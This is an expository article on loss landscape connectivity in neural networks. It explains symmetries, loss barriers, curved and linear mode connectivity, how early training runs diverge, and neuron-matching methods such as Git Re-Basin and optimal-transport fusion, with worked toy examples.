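# What loss landscape connectivity says about whether trained networks share solutions

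## Basins, barriers and what counts as the same solution

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes through a series of layers, each made of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Training is the search for good weights. Most training algorithms are variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small batch of examples, computes the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

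A training run is one complete training of a network. Its randomness comes mainly from the starting weights and the order of the examples, which are both fixed by a number called the seed. Large language models are trained in stages, first pretraining on a large amount of text and then post-training or fine-tuning, and each stage has its own random choices and its own seed. The founding experiments on this subject mostly used image classifiers, which are trained in a single stage from random weights.

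If a network has a million weights, each setting of them is a point in a million-dimensional space, called weight space. Treating the loss at each point as a height gives a surface called the loss landscape. Two runs with different seeds usually end at points far apart in weight space, yet they reach nearly identical performance. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) lists this among the puzzles of deep learning. Whether the two networks have found the same solution matters to anyone who has studied one run and wants to draw conclusions about another. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a goal that an AI system learned in training would appear again with a new seed, or whether safety behavior varies between runs. The question also matters to a developer who wants to average the weights of two models without losing the performance of either.

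### Symmetries and the order of neurons

Some of the distance between two networks comes only from how their neurons are labeled. A symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every possible input. The best-known symmetry is permutation, which reorders the neurons in a layer. Their order is arbitrary, so neurons 3 and 7 can trade places as long as each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights.

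In symbols, let W₁ and b₁ be the weights and biases that produce a layer's signals, W₂ the weights with which the next layer reads them, and P a permutation matrix, that is, a table of zeros and ones that shuffles a list. The reordered network has

W₁′ = PW₁,  b₁′ = Pb₁,  W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ,

where Pᵀ undoes the shuffle. The function survives because the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, so shuffling before that step and shuffling after it give the same result. The number of such reorderings is enormous. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^3498 for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons and about 10^55109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Their upper estimate for the atoms in the observable universe is 10^82. Every one of those rearranged copies sits at its own point in weight space, at exactly the same height.

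Networks have other symmetries besides permutation. Many use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. In such a network, multiplying everything that enters a neuron by 10 and dividing everything that leaves it by 10 doesn't change the output. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have further symmetries, including rotations of their internal coordinates (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*). Matching means applying such symmetries to align one network's weights with another's.

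### Four senses of "the same solution"

In the strictest sense, two networks share a solution if their weights are equal up to a symmetry, meaning that some reordering or rescaling turns one network exactly into the other. Such networks agree on every input, so a single disagreement rules out such a symmetry. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) separately trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes). The two gave different answers on 19.97% of the test images, so no symmetry relates them.

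Two networks lie in the same basin if loss stays low along the straight line between them in weight space. Researchers often check this after matching the networks' neurons, since a different ordering of neurons can put a network in a distant copy of the basin. Because the loss is averaged over a dataset, networks in the same basin may still behave differently on a given example.

A third possibility is that the networks give the same outputs on inputs drawn from the training distribution. Equal scores do not establish this. Fully trained networks of the kind in Garipov and colleagues' comparison each classify about 78.5% of the test images correctly, but two of them still assign different labels to a fifth of those images because they make different mistakes.

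Lastly, the networks may share a mechanism. A network's mechanism is the set of input features it relies on, which can be seen from which changes to the input leave its predictions intact. For example, one classifier might recognize cows by their outline and another by the grass behind them. They agree on ordinary farm photographs, but only the first still recognizes a cow on a beach. Networks that share a mechanism can be expected to behave alike out of distribution (on inputs unlike the training data), but agreement on the training data alone doesn't justify that expectation. *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) points out that large networks can represent many functions that nearly coincide on the training examples and differ vastly elsewhere.

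If two networks are equal up to a symmetry, they are the same in every other sense once matching has aligned them to the same point. No other implication between these senses holds automatically. A shared basin is comparatively easy to test for, but people who ask whether two networks are the same usually care about mechanism and about behavior in untested situations. The central question is therefore how far evidence for one sense of "the same" supports another.

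### The loss barrier

The usual evidence for a shared basin comes from walking in a straight line from one network to the other. Take networks A and B with the same architecture and a mixing fraction λ between 0 and 1, and form a new network in which every weight is λ times A's value plus (1−λ) times B's. At λ = 1 this is A, at λ = 0 it is B, and at λ = ½ it is their average. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss on this line above the weighted average of the two networks' own losses:

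barrier(A, B) = max over λ of { L(λA + (1−λ)B) − [λL(A) + (1−λ)L(B)] }.

Two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is about zero. "Mode" is an older word for a low point in the loss that training finds.

This is Entezari and colleagues' version of the formula. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses an earlier version that subtracts the plain mean of the two losses instead. The versions agree when A and B have the same loss. But suppose A has a loss of 0.2, B has a loss of 0.6, and the loss climbs steadily from A to B. The highest loss on the path is B's own, so subtracting the plain mean of 0.4 gives a barrier of 0.2. Subtracting the weighted average gives a barrier of zero, which fits the absence of a hump between A and B.

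A network small enough to work out by hand shows how badly the raw barrier can mislead. It has one input x, two ReLU neurons and no biases, and is meant to output |x|, the absolute value of x. Network A has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1). Its first neuron outputs x when x is positive, its second outputs −x when x is negative, and their sum is |x|. Network B has input weights (−1, 1) and the same output weights, so it also computes |x|, but with the two neurons swapped.

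On the line between them the first input weight is λ·1 + (1−λ)·(−1) = 2λ−1, and the second is 1−2λ. The output weights stay at 1. The mixed network therefore outputs |2λ−1|·|x|. Take the inputs x = 1 and x = −1, where the correct answer is 1, and use the squared error as the loss. At both inputs the loss is

(1 − |2λ−1|)².

The loss is 0 at both ends of the line and 0.25 a quarter of the way along. At the midpoint the input weights cancel, so the network outputs 0 for every input and the loss is 1. The barrier is therefore 1, which is also the loss of a network with all its weights set to zero. Yet A and B compute the same function. Swapping B's two neurons changes its input weights to (1, −1) and leaves its output weights at (1, 1), which makes B identical to A and removes the barrier.

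Rescaling can create an even higher barrier. Multiplying A's input weights by 100 and dividing its output weights by 100 leaves the function as |x|. But halfway back to A, the input weights have size 50.5 and the output weights are 0.505, so the network outputs about 25.5·|x| and the squared error is about 600. Larger factors raise the barrier without limit. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, also derive cases in which the barrier between two perfect solutions has no upper bound. Entezari and colleagues still leave rescaling out, arguing that SGD tends to settle on balanced weights and so favors one scaling over the rest. SGD does not favor any particular ordering of the neurons.

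A high barrier can therefore separate identical functions. Adding one weight to the toy network shows that networks with no barrier between them can also compute different functions. The new weight is a constant c added to the output, with c = 0 in network A. Network C has the same input weights as A but has output weights (0, 0) and c = 1, so it outputs 1 for every input. On the line between them the output is λ|x| + (1−λ), which equals 1 at x = 1 and x = −1 for every λ. The barrier on those training inputs is therefore zero, and both networks fit the training data perfectly. But at x = 3, A outputs 3 and C outputs 1. The two networks are in the same basin, as measured on the training data, even though they use different mechanisms.

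The barrier is still zero when the test data are x = 3 and x = −3, even though network A now has a loss of 0 and network C a loss of 4. This is because the loss on the line between them never rises above the weighted average of the two end losses. Theus and colleagues' definition of linear mode connectivity excludes this case, because it requires comparable losses at the two ends as well as a flat line between them. Anyone who reports a barrier on new data should also report the two end losses.

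### Measuring a barrier on real networks

The formula takes the maximum over every λ, but a computer can try only some of them. Frankle and colleagues evaluated 30 evenly spaced points. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses 51, including the ends, and computes the loss at each on the full test set. Entezari and colleagues found that the value at the midpoint was within 0.0001 of the maximum in their experiments and reported only that, which saved a great deal of computation over thousands of networks. This shortcut depends on the peak lying near the middle, which it usually does. For a single pair of networks, though, a full curve takes little computation and also reveals any unusual shape.

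Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which shift and scale each signal using a mean and standard deviation stored during training. A mixed network was never trained, so it has no stored values of its own. Garipov and colleagues therefore computed them with an extra pass over the data for each point on their paths. Without this step, a measured rise in loss may come partly from using the wrong means and standard deviations.

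Whether to measure barriers on training data or test data depends on the purpose. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, use the training loss because they study the landscape that training moves through. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study of language-model pretraining, uses text held out from every model's training, so that memorized passages cannot distort the comparison. The choice can change whether two networks count as connected. For small image classifiers, Frankle and colleagues found essentially the same barriers on both kinds of data. For two larger ones trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the barriers were slightly higher on training data. With one of these, Inception-v3, pairs of networks that counted as connected on test data did not count as connected on training data anywhere in the range the team examined.

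Loss and accuracy can also give different results, because accuracy depends only on which class the network ranks highest, while cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, also depends on how confident the network is. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) describes mixed networks with lower loss than the networks at the ends, though the loss still had a hump along the line, with a matching drop in accuracy. Measuring from the ends can miss such a hump, so the study measured it from the low points on either side. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) matched pairs of widened ResNet-20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and moved each network a tenth of the way toward its partner. Test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average, whereas the same step without matching lowered it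 slightly. Mixed networks can therefore be slightly better than the end networks when they are close to an end and worse in the middle, which a single summary number does not show.

Measured barriers are never exactly zero, so a study needs a threshold. Frankle and colleagues counted a rise in error of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier, a margin that allows for noise and matches the rises that earlier researchers had accepted along curved paths. They averaged over three starting points and three runs from each. *Learned, Then Lost* instead compares pretraining runs with twin runs that share their seed, and judges each barrier against those between 28 pairs of runs with different seeds. The second approach is more useful for language models, because a rise of 0.05 in cross-entropy is hard to interpret without knowing how large a rise a change of seed alone produces.

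### Curved paths and why attention moved to straight lines

Without matching, the straight line between two independently trained networks usually passes through a region of very high loss. Garipov and colleagues trained pairs of VGG-16, a classic image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Each network misclassified about 7% of the test images, but in the middle of the line the error reached 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. For ResNet-158 and Wide ResNet-28-10, two newer classifiers, the worst errors along the line were 80% and about 66%. These results seemed to show that every run ends in its own isolated region of low loss.

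In 2018 two groups independently overturned that reading. Garipov and colleagues kept the two trained networks as fixed endpoints and joined them by a path with one adjustable bend, either two straight segments or a smooth curve. They repeatedly picked a random point on the path, computed the loss there and moved the bend to lower it. The loss hardly rose along the resulting path. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the test error along the smooth curve never exceeded 7.01%, the error of the worse endpoint, and the curve was only about one and a half times as long as the straight line. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, borrowed a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones and moved each one to lower its loss, but only at right angles to the chain, adding more networks wherever the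 loss between neighbors was too high. On deep classifiers, the test error along the finished paths rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. They concluded that the solutions are best seen as points in one connected region of low loss.

The solution changes along these paths even though the loss stays flat. Draxler and colleagues compared the test images that their ResNets and DenseNets got wrong, and between any two networks the sets overlapped by at most 70%. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network further along the path. By 40% of the way, this pair did as well as the two endpoints combined, which was possible only if the predictions had already changed substantially.

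In the |x| network, one spare neuron is enough to create a flat curved path from A to B. With only two neurons, the error must rise somewhere along every path. The first neuron's input weight has to go from 1 to −1, so it passes through zero, where the neuron outputs 0 for every input. The other neuron can respond to x = 1 or to x = −1 but not to both, so the network outputs 0 on one of the two inputs and the average squared error is at least ½. A spare third neuron with an output weight of zero makes it possible to avoid this rise. The spare first copies the first neuron's input weight, and then the output weight shifts gradually from the first neuron to the spare. The first neuron now has no effect on the output, so its input weight can move to −1 without changing the error. It then gradually takes over from the second neuron, whose input weight moves to 1. Finally, the second neuron takes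 over from the spare, whose output weight returns to zero. The network has changed from A to B while computing |x| exactly throughout. Draxler and colleagues describe the same maneuver for another textbook problem and suggest that this kind of spare capacity is why large networks have flat paths between their solutions.

If accuracy is the only criterion, a path exists between almost any two networks, A and B. Garipov and colleagues construct one for convolutional ReLU networks without batch normalization. They shrink all of A's weights smoothly toward zero, and the biases at a suitable rate for each layer. Every output then shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the classes and the accuracy stay the same. The path then passes through zero to a shrunken copy of B, which grows back to full size. Accuracy fails only at zero itself. This construction doesn't require A and B to have anything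 in common. The loss rises substantially along the way because the outputs become less confident, and Garipov and colleagues rightly present their own low-loss paths as different and less trivial.

Low loss is a stricter criterion, but large networks seem to meet it almost regardless of how they were trained. Garipov and colleagues cite follow-up work that connected networks trained with different batch sizes, optimizers and kinds of data augmentation. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found multi-dimensional volumes of low loss that join many separately trained networks. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that, for one family of networks, every region below a given loss is connected once the first hidden layer has slightly more neurons than there are training examples. In such a network, a low-loss path joins any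 two good solutions, even if they rely on entirely different features. If nearly every pair is connected, connectivity cannot distinguish pairs that share a mechanism from pairs that do not.

Frankle and colleagues looked at the straight line between two networks because they expected curved paths to connect every network in their study. Once the ordering of the neurons is fixed, the two networks completely determine the straight line, so a low barrier along it reflects the networks themselves rather than a search for a good path. Kwok and colleagues set curved paths aside for similar reasons, noting that such paths may trivially connect most or all solutions. As a practical reason, they add that averaging two networks' weights works only if the loss stays low along the straight line between them. A zero barrier is also necessary for the landscape between two networks to be convex, or bowl-shaped,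 but one flat line does not prove that a whole region is convex.

The straight-line test is informative because most pairs fail it. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* that two independently trained networks are typically not linearly connected, and that there are two known ways to obtain a pair that is. One is to train two networks separately and then reorder the neurons of one to match the other. The other is to train a single network briefly, copy it, and finish training the two copies with the data in different orders.

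## Finding when two training runs separate

Copies of one network end up linearly connected only if the split comes late enough in training. Frankle and colleagues measured how late that is. Their procedure, which later papers call a spawning experiment, has four steps:

1. Start a network from random weights and train it for t steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own data order and its own random augmentation (small changes, such as flips, to the training images).
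4. Measure the barrier between the two finished copies.

Repeating this for many values of t shows when the basin becomes fixed. At t = 0 the copies share their starting weights, so only differences in data order and augmentation can create a barrier. For four of the five classifiers tested, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. For the fifth, LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, it rose by less than one percentage point. Judged by test error, copies of the other four classifiers began to end in the same basin at the following points (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

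| Network | Dataset | Copies end in one basin from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies made later also have less time to move apart, and copies made at the last step are trivially connected. To rule out remaining training time as the explanation, Frankle and colleagues trained the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies for a full-length run after the split, with the learning rate (the size of each step) reset to its starting schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from before, so they depend on the state of the network at step t, not on how much training remained.

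These numbers describe image classifiers from 2019, and the percentages may not hold for language models. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes the method as a basic way to analyze training, with linear mode connectivity as a standard way to compare the copies.

The barrier between two runs forms long before training ends. In *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024) copied a ResNet-20 at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15 and tracked the error along the straight line between the copies' weights as they trained. The epoch-0 copies had a wide barrier of high error between them throughout. Copies made at epochs 1 and 2 had no such barrier at first, but a lower one appeared within 10 to 20 epochs and remained until the end. Between the epoch-15 copies, the error rose only slightly.

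They also derive an estimate of the barrier between two networks that have each reached a low point. Let d be the difference between their weights and H the curvature of the loss (its matrix of second derivatives), assumed to be similar at both ends. The rise at mixing fraction λ is then about

½ · λ(1−λ) · dᵀHd,

which peaks at the midpoint, at dᵀHd/8. Distance therefore adds to the barrier only in directions in which the loss curves. Two networks can be far apart along flat directions without any barrier. The formula drops all terms beyond the second order in d, a risky step for networks as far apart as these, but its predictions were of roughly the right size.

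### One changed weight

In a spawning experiment, the copies receive different data at every step after t. A barrier between them could result from thousands of small differences or from one early difference that training amplified. To distinguish these causes, Kwok and colleagues trained both copies on the same batches with the same augmentation and deterministic hardware settings. They confirmed that two untouched copies finished identical, then changed one copy once, at step t, and trained both to the end.

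The main network was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. The team changed its weights either by imitating one extra training step on a random batch or by adding random noise in all directions. At the start of training, an extra step only 0.01% as large as the initial weights produced a large barrier. The team then restricted the change to fewer and fewer weights, and changing a single weight was still enough. A change that small is well below the numerical noise that ordinary hardware introduces, so the seed alone does not determine the outcome of a run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent result for language models. Repeating a pretraining run with the same seed produced models that were only slightly more similar to the original, in which jailbreaks worked on them, than models trained with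 other seeds.

Sensitivity then dropped sharply. By 0.5% of training, or step 125, the same changes produced much smaller barriers, even though the learning rate was still rising from its low initial value during warm-up. Halfway through training, only a change one tenth the size of the initial weights produced any barrier. This is consistent with the 3% that Frankle and colleagues found for the same kind of network, because changing the weights once disturbs training less than using different data at every later step. Kwok and colleagues compared the two directly and confirmed that the barrier from a single change is a lower bound on the barrier in a spawning experiment.

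The team named this early sensitivity the butterfly effect, after the idea in chaos theory that a tiny disturbance can change the weather weeks later. The name fits the outcome better than the process, because small differences grow exponentially in the standard account of chaos, and neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier did so here. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) derives a more extreme possibility. In a minimal network, training can meet the conditions for "riddled" basins, in which starting points that lead to one result lie arbitrarily close to others that lead elsewhere. No finite precision in the starting point would then be enough to predict where a run ends. The analysis uses a minimal network because analyzing deep networks directly is intractable, so it does not establish that ordinary training behaves this way.

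Kwok and colleagues also varied the training setup. The most stable network had wider layers and about as many weights, but it had 8 layers instead of 20, so the comparison does not isolate width. Lengthening the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training also improved stability. Even together, the wider network and longer warm-up did not remove the barrier when the runs differed at initialization. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, made training less stable than SGD.

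The paper contradicts itself on batch size and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero). According to the main text, larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but the appendix reports the opposite for both. The large-batch runs also lasted 10,000 steps instead of 25,000, which complicates the comparison. The study is good evidence about warm-up and the wide, shallow design, but it does not establish how batch size or weight decay affects stability.

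### Whether the separated copies compute different functions

Two copies could drift apart just because some neurons trade roles, as in the two |x| networks. Kwok and colleagues checked this by reordering the neurons of one copy to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. The barrier did not fall at all, so they infer that the separation produces functional differences. They think a better matching method is unlikely to lower the barrier, because in earlier work this one had lowered barriers at least somewhat between networks with different starting weights.

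A low barrier after matching would have shown that neuron order was the cause, but a high one doesn't rule it out. Ruling it out would require the barrier to stay high under every possible reordering, and each reordering tried gives only an upper bound on the lowest barrier available. There may be no good reordering, or the search may have missed one, as Kwok and colleagues acknowledge. One reason to expect a miss is that the search minimizes distance between weights, not the barrier. Another is that matching tends to work worst in narrow networks like this one. When copies share starting weights, a distance-based search may also leave most neurons where they are. For the transformers in the study, the search never found an order better than the original.

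Predictions provide better evidence. If two networks were equal up to a symmetry, averaging their outputs would not improve accuracy. When Kwok and colleagues averaged the outputs of the original and perturbed ResNets, accuracy was higher for pairs whose internal signals differed more, on a measure that ignores neuron order. This supports their claim that the copies compute different functions, but it doesn't explain the barrier. Linearly connected networks also differed on that measure, and an undiscovered reordering of neurons might still place two different functions in one basin. The pattern also did not appear in vision transformers (image classifiers with the transformer architecture) fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

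### Fine-tuning from a shared base model

Many practical comparisons involve models fine-tuned from the same base model, which share a whole pretraining run. For image models this is usually enough to keep them in one basin, as Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang found in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020). They fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers on chest X-rays and on several kinds of pictures, including clip art and quick sketches. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies, but clear barriers between networks trained on the same tasks from random weights, even when those networks started from identical weights. The fine-tuned copies therefore stay together because of the pretraining, not merely because they share a starting point.

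The fine-tuned copies also made similar mistakes and usually ended closer together. For clip art, the distance between them was 178, against 822 for networks trained from scratch. For X-rays it was 200 against 255, so close that distance would be a poor substitute for measuring the barrier. The X-ray copies had similar internal signals in their early layers, scoring 0.82 where 1 is a perfect match, but scored only 0.16 in the last group of layers, so networks in one basin can still differ considerably near the output.

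Kwok and colleagues reached a similar result with ResNet-50 classifiers pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, or the reverse. When fine-tuning started from late checkpoints (saved states of the network), changing the weights by up to 1% of the initial weight size left barriers of 0.01 or less. When it started from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the barriers were more like those of ordinary training from scratch.

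Longer pretraining did not always lower the barriers between fine-tuned language models. The team took checkpoints of MultiBERT, a reproduction of BERT, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps and fine-tuned each on five language tasks. On two of them, QNLI and RTE, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. That checkpoint also gave the best accuracy after fine-tuning on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. It reached 91%, against 84% for the earliest checkpoint. So a base model can be better for a task even when it is harder to predict where fine-tuning will take it.

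Kwok and colleagues suspect that long pretraining overfits the model to its pretraining data and makes it brittle. They point to the last checkpoint's lower accuracy on these tasks before any fine-tuning. But all the accuracies they compare on QNLI and RTE are between 44% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two options, so the comparison is weak evidence for their explanation.

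OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, showed the same trend. The team fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, starting from checkpoints taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of pretraining. Later checkpoints led to higher barriers. A vision transformer with extra training on a second version of ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as its counterpart without that training. Each fine-tuning result is an average over only two runs, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

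These experiments used one controlled change, but ordinary variation between fine-tuning runs can also put BERT models in separate basins, as a later section describes. The distance between two models' weights doesn't reliably indicate whether they have separated. It rose with the barrier in the ResNets and to some extent in OLMo, but was almost unrelated to it in BERT on QNLI. It is reasonable to guess that two language models fine-tuned from the same base model share a basin, but confirming this requires measuring the barrier between them.

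### How long the starting weights matter

Even if two runs separate in the first steps, their starting weights may or may not affect the finished networks. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the overall scale of the random starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5 in a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128, every network correctly classified more than 99.5% of its training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left this gap essentially unchanged. With Adam, the gap was only 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned SGD recipe, with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and augmentation, eliminated the gap and reached 94.2% accuracy.

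A network with two weights, a and b, shows why training longer may not bring two runs to the same solution. It outputs abx and has the loss (abx − y)². If the steps are very small, a changes at the rate −2(abx − y)bx and b at the rate −2(abx − y)ax. Multiplying the first rate by a and the second by b gives the same number, so a² − b² never changes. Many pairs of weights have the right product, and the starting value of a² − b² determines which pair training reaches, however long it runs. Weight decay shrinks a² − b² exponentially toward zero. Larger steps and noisier batches also change it, but more slowly.

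For this reason, Das and colleagues measure training time with other clocks instead of epochs. The clock for plain SGD is the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps, divided by the batch size. At the low learning rate, it reached only about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000. The clock for weight decay is the decay strength multiplied by the sum of the learning rates. The accuracy gap was still 17.4 points at a clock value of 0.94 but below one point at 4.7. Das and colleagues present these clocks as a way to organize their results, since the proofs cover only simple linear networks.

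Removing the effect of scale does not bring runs into one basin. Adam removed most of that effect here, but in the butterfly-effect study it made runs more likely to separate. These findings are compatible because networks in different basins can have the same accuracy.

Some traces of the random starting weights also survive in transformers. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to untrained models and recorded which token each predicted next. A model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens predicted the same token for up to 10.2% of the texts, and a new seed changed which token it favored. These preferences persist through training, and a method called SeedPrint uses them to distinguish models that differ only in their starting weights. This result does not by itself imply that the models behave differently in ways their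 users care about.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured differences in behavior more directly. They copied small language models at several points in pretraining, continued the copies with different data orders, and compared their disagreement about upcoming text with that of fully independent runs. If the copies share a fraction s of their training, the share of disagreement that disappears is about

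0.857 · s^0.445,

which is close to a square-root law. Sharing half the training removes about 63% of the disagreement. Sharing 3%, the point at which ResNet-20 copies began to end in one basin, removes only about 18% according to this formula. The two studies used very different networks, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured outputs rather than barriers. Still, the contrast is a warning against treating the moment when copies begin to share a basin as the moment when they begin to act alike.

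Sensitivity to small changes does not always fade steadily as language models train. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), a tiny change to a checkpoint at step 2,000 altered 28 of 200 answers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, while accuracy stayed at 56.0%. The same change at step 4,000 altered no answers. The sensitive periods were short and recurred across seeds and model sizes. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of models from different seeds first become more alike, then diverge sharply, and later slowly converge again. Small models never completed the last phase. How similar two runs look can therefore depend on when in training they are compared.

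### What to record before comparing two runs

The most useful fact about two runs is the last checkpoint they share, if there is one. A record of that checkpoint should give its training stage, its step number, the fraction of the stage completed and whether warm-up had ended. Two runs should be described as starting from "the same base model" only if they started from exactly the same saved weights. Base models from separate pretraining runs don't count as the same, even if their data, code and seeds match.

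For the period after the split, the record should list the hardware and software and which random choices the runs still shared, such as data order, augmentation and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). It should also state whether both runs inherited the optimizer's internal state, since a difference there is itself a small perturbation. It should include the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size, weight decay and which weights could change during training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that copies trained from the same checkpoint disagreed two to four times less when they trained only LoRA adapters, which are small add-on matrices, than when they trained all their weights.

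If the shared checkpoint still exists, an investigator can also train two new copies from it as a control, using the same recipe for both and changing only the data order, and then measure the barrier between them. If the barrier between the original pair is much higher, data order is unlikely to be the whole cause, and differences in the recipes are the first thing to examine.

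## Matching the neurons of two networks

A layer of 512 neurons has about 10^1166 possible orderings, and each hidden layer can be reordered independently, so measuring the loss barrier for every combination is infeasible. Practical methods instead optimize a quantity that is much easier to compute, usually the total similarity between neurons that end up in the same position in the two networks.

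### Pairing neurons as an assignment problem

Suppose networks A and B each have a layer of three neurons, and we have a score for how similar each neuron in A is to each neuron in B.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A greedy method takes the highest score first. It pairs A1 with B1 (0.9), then A3 with B3 (0.7), which leaves A2 with B2 (0.3), for a total of 1.9. Pairing A1 with B2 (0.8), A2 with B1 (0.8) and A3 with B3 (0.7) gives a total of 2.3. The greedy method does worse because it pairs B1 with A1, even though A1 matches B2 nearly as well and A2 has no other good match.

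Three neurons allow only six pairings, so it is easy to check that 2.3 is the highest total. For larger layers, a shortcut is to assign each neuron a number so that, for any neuron in A and any neuron in B, the two numbers add up to at least their similarity. A complete pairing uses each neuron once, so its total can't exceed the sum of all the numbers. Here, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 for A's neurons and 0.5, 0.4 and 0 for B's meet the condition. They sum to 2.3, so no pairing can have a higher total.

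This is a linear assignment problem. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing, along with a set of numbers that proves it is the best, in polynomial time, as *Model Merging* (2026) notes. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, so matching 512 neurons takes on the order of 10^8 steps, whereas trying every pairing would take about 10^1166.

Some architectures restrict which permutations can be used. ResNets add the input of each block to its output, so the neurons on both sides of the addition have to be in the same order. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) point out in *REPAIR* that all layers feeding into the same running sum must therefore share a single permutation.

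### Optimal-transport fusion

*Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (Singh and Jaggi, 2019) had already used this kind of pairing to merge networks. Optimal transport is the problem of moving piles of material to new places while keeping the total distance moved as small as possible. Here, each neuron in A is a pile, each neuron in B is a destination, and the distance between two neurons compares either their responses to the same inputs or their incoming weights. If the layers are equally wide, an optimal plan can move every pile whole, which makes it a permutation. If the widths differ, the plan splits some piles, so the method can also merge networks of different sizes. *Deep Model Merging* (2024), a survey, describes the method as a generalization of assignment-based methods.

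The procedure matches the neurons in the first hidden layer, applies the result to the incoming weights of the next layer, matches that layer, and continues to the output. Singh and Jaggi tested it on pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers. For two VGG-11 networks with about 90% accuracy, plain weight averaging gave 17.0% and averaging after matching gave 86.0%. For two ResNet-18 networks with about 93% accuracy, the results were 18.5% and 77.0%. After retraining, the matched ResNet average reached 93.8% and the unmatched average reached 93.5%, so accuracy after retraining is poor evidence that the two original networks were connected.

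Matching neurons in a single pass from input to output can miss a swap that only the outgoing weights reveal. Ainsworth and colleagues illustrate this with two tiny networks that copy their input. Both have two neurons in the first layer, with almost equal incoming weights. Network A passes the signal on through its first neuron, and network B through its second. The incoming weights give no reason to swap the neurons, so a single pass leaves them in place, and the averaged network outputs only half its input. If one network's neurons are swapped, the average copies its input almost exactly.

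### Activation matching, weight matching and the straight-through estimator

*Git Re-Basin* introduces three matching methods, each of which reorders network B to fit network A.

Activation matching pairs neurons that respond alike. Run the same n inputs through both networks, and for a given layer record the responses in tables Z_A and Z_B, with one row per neuron and one column per input. The method looks for the permutation P that minimizes

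‖Z_A − PZ_B‖²,

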